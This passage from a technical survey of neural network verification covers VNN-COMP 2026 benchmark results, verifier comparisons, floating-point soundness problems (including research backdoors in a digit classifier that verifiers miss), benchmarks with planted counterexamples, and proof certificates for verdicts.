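Alpha,beta-CROWN had or shared the best score on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. Vibecheck did so on 15 and had no penalties, although its developers had spent only two months on it.

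SuperSimple is a useful baseline because it never splits a problem into cases. On a machine without a GPU, it solved 46% of the regular problems. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. The safeNLP benchmark supplied 662 of its 1,007 counterexamples. Without safeNLP, it found 66% as many counterexamples as the winner and 24% as many proofs. The main benefit of a sophisticated verifier is therefore that it proves more properties.

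The placings also depend on the scoring. All benchmarks carry equal weight, so each of the 12 problems in cersyve is worth 90 times as much as one in safeNLP. A tool scores nothing on benchmarks it doesn't enter. Bright came seventh after entering only 11 benchmarks, but it averaged 91 on those, while PyRAT, in third place, averaged 76 over all 24. Bright might therefore be the better choice for a network it supports.

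Penalties also affect the rankings. NeuralSAT solved 963 of the safeNLP problems but scored zero on that benchmark because of 86 penalties. It would have come third overall instead of fourth if no tool had received penalties.

### Preset ranges with few inputs

The next table shows how many problems each tool solved on five benchmarks with two to six inputs. A dash means the tool has no listed result, because it either didn't enter or solved no problems.

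| Benchmark | Problems | Alpha,beta-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | CORA | nnenum | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (5 inputs) | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 183 | 184 | 183 | 92 |
| Cersyve (2 to 6) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 3 | 6 |
| TLL Verify Bench (2) | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 31 | 14 | – |
| LinearizeNN (4) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 15 |
| LSNC-ReLU (6) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 | – | – | – | – |

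ACAS Xu is no longer much help in judging which family is better, because bound propagation, zonotopes, clause learning and exact star sets all solve at least 98% of its problems within the time limit. Running times still differ. On the first problem in the list, the ten tools that reported that the property holds took between 1 second (nnenum) and 98 seconds (NNV).

A large network isn't necessarily hard to verify if it has few inputs. The TLL collection contains networks with up to 67 million parameters, yet several tools solved all 32 problems. Each network has two inputs, both between −2 and 2, and a structure in which many weights are zero. The Cersyve problems cover a controller's entire bounded state space rather than small regions around examples, and three tools solved them all.

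Sampling also suits networks with few inputs. SobolBox, which infers output ranges from sampled points, solved every TLL and LinearizeNN problem without a penalty. However, its "proved" verdicts are unsound, which led to two penalties on cGAN, a benchmark on image generators with five inputs. These penalties brought its cGAN total to −110 despite 19 correct verdicts.

LSNC-ReLU is the exception to this group's good results. Its specifications concern the stability of a simulated quadrotor's controller over ring-shaped sets of states. Alpha,beta-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 problems, whereas PyRAT found eight counterexamples, NNV found nine, and neither proved any property. The alpha,beta-CROWN team proposed this benchmark and had already reported that Clip-and-Verify, a general technique, speeds up stability problems of this kind. A general method may therefore fail even on problems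 with few inputs.

### Norm balls around images

The image benchmarks separate the tools much more clearly.

| Benchmark | Problems | Alpha,beta-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | NNV | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 160 | 158 | 119 | 137 | 105 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 177 | 178 | 110 | 136 | 90 | 35 |
| ViT (vision transformers) | 200 | 123 | 111 | 70 | 63 | – | – |
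| VGG16 | 18 | 18 | 16 | 15 | 15 | – | – |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 36 | 22 | 1 | – | – | – |

On CIFAR-100, SuperSimple and alpha,beta-CROWN each found 33 counterexamples, but alpha,beta-CROWN also produced 127 proofs and SuperSimple produced none. The benchmark excluded every problem that plain CROWN could prove, so SuperSimple's bounds were unlikely to prove any that remained. The tools that did well combine bound propagation with branch and bound. Bright, a simpler tool of this kind, solved 122 problems on CIFAR-100 and 140 on TinyImageNet.

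CORA entered both of these benchmarks, but the results list nothing for it. It had solved 184 ACAS Xu problems using zonotopes with input and neuron splitting. PyRAT also uses zonotopes and did much better on the images, so the choice of abstract domain alone doesn't explain CORA's failure.

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on the input region and the network's operations as well as its size. VGG16 has 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values, but alpha,beta-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of these properties let only one pixel change, while others let every pixel change. Alpha,beta-CROWN solved only 62% of the problems for the ViT networks, which have at most 76,000 parameters. Transformers multiply computed values by one another and use softmax, and both operations are harder to bound than a ReLU.

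ACT had the highest ViT score because it reported proofs for all 200 problems, compared with 123 for alpha,beta-CROWN. This result is hard to interpret because the benchmark excludes nearly all problems with known adversarial examples, and Ladner and colleagues caution that it may therefore not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks. Leaving out its ViT results wouldn't change the order of the top four tools.

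The tools found violations of some traffic sign properties but proved none. The networks are partly or fully binarised, and their sign function has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. This makes ordinary attacks less useful and may explain why PyRAT found only one counterexample. None of the tool descriptions mentions the Boolean encoding for binarised networks, so the competition didn't test the method that seems most suitable for them.

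### Boxes built from sentences, camera movements and distortions

Semantic specifications range from 30-dimensional boxes around sentence embeddings to boxes around thousands of pixels.

| Benchmark | Problems | Alpha,beta-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | CORA | nnenum | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeNLP | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,047 | 963 | 897 | 841 | 823 |
| MetaRoom | 100 | 99 | 99 | 98 | 98 | 90 | 52 | – |
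| Distribution shift | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 | – | 61 |

SafeNLP mostly tests the search for counterexamples, because 662 of its 1,080 properties are false. SuperSimple's attack found counterexamples to all 662. Of the 418 true properties, SuperSimple proved 161, CORA 258, PyRAT 387, and the top two tools all 418. The network has only 128 hidden ReLUs, so branch and bound can usually finish within the 20-second limit.

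MetaRoom has 5,376 inputs, compared with 30 for safeNLP, but tools from several families still solved at least 90% of MetaRoom. The camera movements are so small that each pixel changes very little, which probably leaves few neurons unstable.

### Properties that compare two runs

The extended track included properties that relate two copies of an aircraft network or two different networks. In the "isomorphic" benchmark, alpha,beta-CROWN solved all 50 problems, PyRAT 40, Vibecheck 38 and CORA 32. PyRAT did better than Vibecheck, possibly because its zonotopes can represent relations between the two networks. The monotonicity benchmark was much easier. All 50 of its properties were false, and four tools found a counterexample to each one.

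Alpha,beta-CROWN received full credit for all 245 extended problems, but at least one of those verdicts is disputable. On the 50 problems in the adaptive cruise control benchmark, it reported 34 proofs, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 counterexamples, so at least one problem must have received both verdicts. The rules allow both verdicts when a counterexample violates the property only within a small numerical tolerance.

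### Loose bounds with splitting, or tighter bounds without it

Comparing two simple entrants gives a rough test of what splitting contributes. Agate used interval arithmetic, which gives the loosest bounds, and repeatedly split the input region. SuperSimple used the tighter bounds of CROWN and alpha-CROWN but never split. Agate came last because a bug made its counterexamples invalid, but its proofs are still informative.

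| Benchmark | Inputs | Proofs by Agate | Proofs by SuperSimple | Most proofs by any tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLL Verify Bench | 2 | 6 | – | 20 |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 0 | 14 | 59 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 85 | 54 | 139 |
| SafeNLP | 30 | 162 | 161 | 418 |
| CORA benchmark | 784 or 3,072 | 0 | 21 | 25 |
| MalBeWare | About 4,000 | 0 | 120 | 121 |

Splitting made up for the loose bounds on ACAS Xu, but it didn't help at all on images or on the malware classifiers in MalBeWare. LinearizeNN doesn't fit this pattern. Its networks have only four inputs, but they contain an image generator followed by a controller, so interval bounds can loosen over many layers.

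Agate is an early implementation and ran on a GPU, while SuperSimple did not use one, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. The results still agree with the reasons given earlier for splitting inputs in aircraft networks and neurons in image classifiers. Some benchmarks have also become too easy to distinguish modern tools. For example, SuperSimple solved 149 of the 150 MalBeWare problems.

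### Certified training and the cost of finishing

Certified training is meant to produce networks whose robustness is easier to prove. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, who wrote SuperSimple, trained six image classifiers this way and ran alpha,beta-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, 2,994 of the 60,000 problems (4.99%) timed out. These timeouts alone took about 35 days of computing time.

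| Images and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

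Timeouts can make it unclear which network is more robust. In the first two rows, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy, but the verifier reached no verdict on 14.33% of that network's problems. If the property holds in all of those problems, the wide network's robust accuracy is 74.61%, which is higher than the narrower network's maximum of 72.62%.

The CIFAR-10 networks trained for ε = 8/255 had far fewer timeouts than those trained for 2/255, despite the larger radius. Training against larger input changes probably makes a network easier to bound, but its accuracy on unchanged inputs is much lower.

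Kaulen chose 60 of these problems for the competition. For each network, he took two that alpha,beta-CROWN had solved within 10 seconds, two that took it 10 to 100 seconds, three that took it 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three on which it timed out. The competition allowed about six minutes per problem on average. Alpha,beta-CROWN solved 38, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20, PyRAT 16 and SuperSimple 11. All 11 of SuperSimple's results were counterexamples, and no other tool found more counterexamples, so the remaining difficulty is again in proving properties.

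### Placings since 2024

Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) ranked eight tools in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven in 2025, after an eighth team withdrew.

| Tool | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha,beta-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Marabou | 3 | – | – |
| nnenum | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 5 |
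| CORA | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| NeuralSAT | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 2 |

Only alpha,beta-CROWN, in first place, and NNV, in fifth, have kept their positions. The regular track grew from 12 benchmarks in 2024 to 16 in 2025 and 24 in 2026, so a change in rank does not necessarily reflect a change in the tool. For example, NeuralSAT fell from second place in 2025 to fourth in 2026, although both reports list the same version of its code. New rivals, new benchmarks and stricter checks of counterexamples could all have contributed. PyRAT stayed third but moved from a machine without a GPU to one with a GPU.

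### Do verifiers complement each other?

*Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) tested eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers to see whether lower-ranked tools solve problems that the winner cannot, which a ranking alone doesn't show. It found that no single tool was best on every problem. König's doctoral thesis, *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (2025), gives detailed results.

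The study used 41 MNIST and 38 CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 images for each. The main experiment tested robustness in an L-infinity ball with ε = 0.012, or about three brightness steps. Each tool had an hour per problem. Unlike competition teams, the researchers kept the default settings, because most users would do the same. The experiments took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time in total.

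The following table covers the ReLU networks without max-pooling, with 2,500 problems per image collection. The number in brackets is how many problems a tool solved that no other tool on the same type of hardware did.

| Tool | Hardware | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | CPU | 1,799 (16) | 841 (31) |
| nnenum | CPU | 1,754 (18) | 76 (8) |
| Marabou | CPU | 1,001 (20) | 400 (0) |
| Neurify | CPU | 871 (26) | 915 (119) |
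| BaBSB | CPU | 358 (23) | 307 (0) |
| Alpha,beta-CROWN | GPU | 2,247 (0) | 1,828 (7) |
| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,103 (18) | 1,639 (20) |
| BaDNB | GPU | 1,188 (8) | 2,332 (250) |

Alpha,beta-CROWN solved the most MNIST problems, but at least one of the other two GPU tools also solved each problem it did. BaDNB, which combines branch and bound with a dual formulation, came last on MNIST and first on CIFAR-10. Most of the CIFAR-10 problems had counterexamples, so BaDNB's first place there is better evidence of its ability to find violations than of its ability to prove robustness.

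Combining two tools brought only a modest gain, although König calls the complementarity strong. VeriNet and nnenum, run for half an hour each, solved 1,817 MNIST problems, 1% more than the 1,799 that VeriNet solved alone in an hour. For CIFAR-10, combining Neurify and VeriNet raised the total by 5%, from 915 to 963.

Some of the differences also come from what the software supports rather than from the verification method. Each of the five CPU tools failed on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 CIFAR-10 problems because of unsupported network structures or unexplained errors. Many of Neurify's MNIST failures occurred because it could not read images stored in three dimensions. These failures matter to users, but they don't show that Neurify's method, symbolic intervals, is a poor way to verify those networks.

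The methods' relative performance depended more clearly on the radius. The tests covered nine values of ε from 0.004 to 0.04. On MNIST, Marabou did poorly for small radii but became competitive for large ones. Across all nine radii, it solved 784 problems that no other CPU tool solved, compared with 411 for VeriNet. As the region grows, a solver that works through the cases of unstable neurons may gain an advantage over methods that rely on bounds.

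The activation function also mattered. Among networks with tanh, VeriNet solved 556 of 600 problems on MNIST and alpha,beta-CROWN solved 319, but on CIFAR-10 VeriNet solved none and alpha,beta-CROWN solved 497.

König also reanalysed the 2022 competition and found much less complementarity among the GPU tools. An early version of alpha,beta-CROWN solved nearly every problem the others did. König attributes the difference mainly to the competition's smaller selection, which had only 17 networks for image robustness. Tuning is another plausible reason, since teams can adjust their tools to the benchmarks in advance. In the same data, Marabou still solved 36 problems on convolutional and residual networks that no other tool solved.

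### Hardware, tuning and the choice of problems

Ten of the 13 tools in 2026 used a GPU machine. The three without one came ninth, eleventh and twelfth, so the results don't show how much of their low ranking was due to their methods and how much to the lack of a GPU. König tried to correct for cost by dividing the GPU tools' time limit by 46.9, the ratio of cloud rental prices. Alpha,beta-CROWN's total for the MNIST ReLU networks fell only from 2,247 to 2,245, still far above VeriNet's 1,799, so higher spending doesn't fully explain its lead on that set. König calls the comparison illustrative because it depends on many assumptions about prices.

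Teams differ in how much they tune their tools. NNV's developers choose a sequence of analyses for each benchmark, while NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning. Ladner and colleagues list reduced tuning as one idea for future competitions. Six of the report's nine authors also belong to competing teams, although the results and scoring scripts are public.

Teams also propose many of the benchmarks. The alpha,beta-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 in the regular track, one of them with outside collaborators. Alpha,beta-CROWN lost points only on benchmarks from this group, so it would still have won without them, with 1,700 points out of 1,700 to about 1,633 for Vibecheck.

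Problem selection has a larger effect on what the percentages mean. The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT benchmarks exclude problems that are easy to prove, and the certified-training set deliberately includes timeouts. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites networks so that they compute the same function but have more unstable neurons. A solved rate of 80% on CIFAR-100 therefore does not estimate how often the tool would succeed on ordinary test images.

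König tested only L-infinity balls, and none of the benchmark descriptions for the 2026 competition specifies an L1 or L2 ball, so users can't rely on the competition ranking to choose a tool for those regions. For L2, separate experiments such as those on SDP-CROWN are more relevant.

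## How far can a verdict of robust be trusted?

A "proved" verdict can be wrong even if the method behind it is sound in theory. The verifier may have a bug or make a rounding error. The proof may also be correct for a network that computes with exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds its results and gives a different answer. Meng and colleagues give each method three labels, but none covers how the method handles rounding, so tools with identical labels can offer different guarantees.

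### Why the order of additions matters

Most networks run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which represents whole numbers exactly only up to 2^24, or 16,777,216. The next number it can store is 16,777,218. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives a result halfway between the two, and the default rule rounds it back down. The order of a sum therefore affects the answer:

- (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0
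- (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

In 64-bit arithmetic both sums equal 1, and the same problem starts at 2^53.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* points out that the standard file format for networks doesn't fix the order of additions. The order can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs in a batch. A GPU splits long sums among parallel processors, so the order can even vary between runs.

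We can add such a sum to the running example by writing the margin as 1.5 + d − h1 − h2, where d = 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216. Over the real numbers d is 1, so this is the original network and its margin is at least 0.5. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding from left to right, d is 0 and the margin falls to −0.5 along the edge x1 = 1. A verifier that uses real arithmetic would correctly prove the property, but the deployed network would violate it.

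### Theoretical and practical soundness

*No Soundness in the Real World* calls a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the real-number network, and practically sound if they hold for every output the deployed network can produce. The paper proves that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness.

Verifiers that account for rounding error round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The resulting range contains the exact result, but it may not contain what a network computes when it adds the same numbers in a different order. For example, suppose a verifier evaluates 1 + 1 + ω − ω in 32-bit floating point, where ω = 16,777,216. From left to right, no step needs rounding, so interval arithmetic returns exactly 2. A deployed network that computes ω + 1 + 1 − ω rounds away both ones and gets 0. If the verifier had used the network's order, its range would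 have been 0 to 4, which contains both results.

The paper proves that if the deployed network may add terms in any order, interval arithmetic can miss a possible output under any rounding rule. The same holds for zonotopes, and the bounds of CROWN and DeepPoly reduce to interval arithmetic on a sum of constants. Sorting the terms from largest to smallest doesn't solve the problem. A verifier could use the order that gives the most extreme result, but the researchers suspect that finding it is NP-hard. Interval arithmetic is sound if the verifier knows the deployed network's exact order, precision and rounding rule.

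To test real tools, the researchers added backdoors to a digit classifier that Wong and Kolter had trained for robustness. Each backdoor contains a sum whose result depends on the deployment. When triggered, the backdoor changes the network's predictions, and accuracy falls from 98.11% to 0.11%. The researchers ran the order-based backdoors in eight deployments, which combined two software libraries, a CPU or GPU, and batches of one or ten images. The table also shows how ten set-ups of eight verification methods performed on 100 test images.

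| Backdoor | Sum that triggers it | Deployments affected | Verifier set-ups that missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | ω + 1 − ω | Either 32-bit or 64-bit, by design | 10 of 10 |
| Order1 | Groups of large positive terms, a 1, and large negative terms | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order2 | 512 terms that add up to 2, then ω − ω | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order3 | 512 ones, then ω − ω | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

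With PyTorch on a GPU, Order1 ruined the predictions for single images but not for batches of ten. The four set-ups that detected Order2 used DeepPoly, DeepZ or their refined versions. The researchers attribute the detections to luck, since wider intervals or a different order of additions can happen to include the bad result.

These backdoors require an attacker who controls the weights, and Order3 never took effect in the deployments tested. The experiment therefore demonstrates a security risk but doesn't measure how often ordinary networks violate a proved property.

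### Rounding in ordinary networks

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a certifier on ordinary networks. The certifier multiplies a Lipschitz constant by the radius and checks that the margin is larger than the product. Its code is formally verified and uses exact fractions, so the certifier itself makes no rounding errors.

Murray nevertheless found false certificates for 32-bit classifiers trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. They occurred at L2 radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far too small to matter in most applications. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search found no test image with a false certificate.

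The result changed when Murray added a bias of a million to each neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two nearly cancel, but the large intermediate values greatly increase rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier certified 9,549 of 10,000 images as robust at a radius of 0.3. The search refuted 24 of these certificates. After similar changes, it refuted 204 certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10. The true numbers may be higher because the search can miss counterexamples.

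Murray's own certifier requires the margin to exceed the usual Lipschitz allowance plus a bound on the rounding error anywhere in the ball. It rejects every refuted certificate and takes milliseconds per image. The extra requirement lowers verified accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR-10, where using measurements from a 64-bit run recovers most of the loss. The theory has a machine-checked proof, but the Python program that implements it does not. The certifier also assumes standard rounding to nearest and covers only activation functions, such as ReLU, that introduce no rounding of their own.

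Accounting for rounding can make other methods much less useful. GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly that accounts for rounding, certified almost nothing on four of Murray's five image models in 32-bit arithmetic. According to Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness for this 2026 competition tool only when it runs on a CPU.

### Verifying the code that runs

A software verifier can analyse the network's C code, including the order of operations and the rounding, so it can reveal errors that don't appear in a real-number model. For example, the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x increases over the real numbers. But in 32-bit arithmetic, raising x from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the output from 0.9375 to about 0.9374999.

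*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight software verifiers on 912 C programs with known answers. The programs ranged from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, and each verifier had 900 seconds of processor time per program. On average, they gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%.

| Software verifier | Correct verdicts | False alarms | False proofs |
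|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The average tool solved 42% of the problems on single layers but less than 10% in every category of complete networks. So although software verifiers check the right thing, the code that runs, they cannot yet handle the image classifiers that real-number verifiers can.

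Known answers also helped developers find mistakes in their tools. Everyone who wrote the study works on ESBMC, and an earlier version of their benchmark exposed a faulty algorithm in that tool. ESBMC's wrong verdicts on the current benchmark fell from 295 to none in its 2024 version, then rose to ten in its 2025 version.

### Planting counterexamples

Competition organisers usually detect false proofs through counterexamples found by other tools, so a mistake can go unnoticed if nobody finds one. In 2023, Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a vision transformer benchmark, but the results later turned out to be unsound because of its use of an external solver.

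In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) addressed this by training networks with hidden counterexamples. For each selected input, they chose a nearby point at random and a wrong class for it. They then trained the network towards two conflicting goals, which were to misclassify that point and to resist attacks elsewhere in the ball. They kept the margin of misclassification small because a large one would make the point easier to find. Afterwards, they discarded any problem whose counterexample a stronger attack could find.

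The benchmark has 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples. It also includes problems without planted counterexamples, so developers can't assume that every property is false. Zhou and colleagues found bugs in alpha,beta-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. But a tool that always answers "unknown" would pass, and a good result doesn't rule out bugs in features the benchmark doesn't use.

Kaulen and colleagues report that every property in the 2025 competition version was false. The 2026 version has 60 problems, and five tools each proved 14 of them. NeuralSAT received eight penalties and alpha,beta-CROWN received one.

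### Building problems from logical formulas

SAT ReLU turns logical formulas into ReLU networks. The property is false exactly when the formula has a solution, so the correct verdict is known for every problem. The competition version contains 50 formulas with a solution and 50 without, so it can expose both false proofs and false alarms.

The related software benchmark constructs formulas with and without a solution. To make a formula with a solution, the program chooses the solution first and adds only clauses that it satisfies. To make a formula without one, the program starts with the contradiction "x1" and "not x1", then repeatedly replaces a clause with two longer ones. For example, "x1" becomes "x1 or x2" and "x1 or not x2". The two new clauses together mean the same as the old one, so the contradiction remains.

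PeSCo's ten false proofs were all on networks of this type. In the 2026 neural network competition, alpha,beta-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright solved all 100 problems without a penalty, while SuperSimple received 14 penalties and CORA one. The competition also penalises invalid counterexamples, so these penalties, like those on SoundnessBench, don't necessarily indicate false proofs. SAT ReLU networks have only one hidden layer, so testing on them can't reveal errors in how verifiers handle convolutions or transformers.

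### When does a counterexample count?

Checking a counterexample also involves rounding. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance in the specification's constraints, including the limits of the input region, so two opposite verdicts could both count as correct.

Suppose the margin in the running example is 2.00005 − h1 − h2 and the tolerance is 0.0001. The smallest margin on the square is 0.00005, so a proof of robustness is correct. At x1 = 1.0001 and x2 = 0, just outside the square, the margin is −0.00015, and a tool with this tolerance would accept the point as a counterexample. It would then be refuting robustness on a slightly larger region than the one the proof covers.

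The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers then run the network on a CPU with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and check the output.

| Input | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the region, even slightly | Any | Invalid |
| Inside the region | Violates the property exactly | Full points, and proofs by other tools count as wrong |
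| Inside the region | Misses a violation by at most 0.0001 | Full points, but proofs by other tools stand |

In the example, the point (1, 0) belongs in the last row because its margin is 0.00005. Opposite verdicts can therefore still both earn points, but a point that only nearly violates the specification no longer counts as evidence against a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run also has rounding errors. If rounding turned a tiny positive margin into a negative one, a proof that is correct over the real numbers would still lose points.

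### Proofs that another program can check

A counterexample is easy to check, but trusting a "proved" verdict normally requires trusting the whole verifier. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), mature verifiers are so large and complex that verifying them directly is close to infeasible. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes the alternative, in which the verifier outputs a proof and only the much smaller program that checks the proof has to be verified.

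*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced such proofs for Marabou. The proof is a tree that repeats the verifier's case splits, and each final case has a list of multipliers that lead to a contradiction. In the running example, take the case where both neurons are active. The equations are h1 = z1, h2 = z2, z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. Multiplying each by 1 and adding them gives

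h1 + h2 = 2·x1

A violation requires the left side to be at least 2.5, but the right side is at most 2. The four multipliers are the certificate for this case. The Farkas lemma, a standard theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the linear constraints have no solution (*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, 2023).

The checker must confirm that the tree starts from the right query, that every split covers both states of a neuron, and that the multipliers work in every final case. A proof may also contain lemmas, which are tighter bounds that the verifier derived. The checker must confirm that each lemma follows from a permitted rule.

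If a proof check fails, the property may still be true, because rounding errors may have invalidated only the proof. An SMT solver that produces its own proofs can then try to repair the failed case. Large proofs are a practical obstacle, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) studies how to shorten them.

A valid certificate removes the need to trust the search, but it proves only what the constraints express. If they describe a network that computes with real numbers, the certificate doesn't cover rounding in the deployed network.

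### Proving that a bounding rule is sound

Researchers can prove once that a bounding rule works for every network, rather than check each result. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) automates this proof with a tool called ProveSound. The user writes the rule in a small specialised language, and an SMT solver searches for a case where the rule fails.

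For example, the upper line for an unstable ReLU is u·(z − l)/(u − l). The solver searches for numbers l < 0 < u and z between l and u for which ReLU(z) lies above the line. None exist, so the rule is sound. If the −l were missing from the numerator, the solver could return l = −2, u = 2 and z = 2, where the faulty line has height 1 but the ReLU outputs 2.

Rules such as DeepPoly's are harder to check because they refer to other neurons, and the proof has to cover networks of any shape. ProveSound uses symbols instead of fixed weights and connections to represent the part of the network that a rule can affect, so Singh and colleagues can prove a rule sound for networks with any number of layers. The proof covers the mathematical rule but not the program that implements it, so a coding mistake could still make the verifier unsound.

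### Which families yield certificates most easily?

Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs for UNSAT verdicts as a long-term goal for the competition. How hard these proofs would be to produce depends on the method. The following comparison is based on the mathematics of each family of methods.

| Reduction family | Possible certificate | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| SAT/LP encoding | A tree of cases with multipliers for each final case | The number of cases |
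| MILP encoding | The same kind of tree | The solver's cuts and the neuron ranges behind M also need proofs |
| QCQP/SDP encoding | One set of dual multipliers | Confirming that a large matrix is positive semidefinite despite rounding |
| Layerwise propagation | The slopes and multipliers for each bound, or all the pieces for exact star sets | Recomputing the bounds with safe rounding |
| Discretisation | The checked points and a proof of the Lipschitz constant | The number of points |
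| Abstract interpretation | The shape that encloses each layer's values | Confirming that each layer maps one shape into the next |

A single dual bound is the easiest to certify. For the semidefinite bound in the running example, the multiplier t = 1.5 is a complete certificate, regardless of how the solver found it. A single pass of bound propagation is also easy to certify, since the checker can repeat the calculation with the same slopes.

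Branch and bound loses much of this advantage because every final case needs its own certificate. Cutting planes can greatly reduce the number of cases, but a checker would also need a proof that each cut from the MILP solver is valid.
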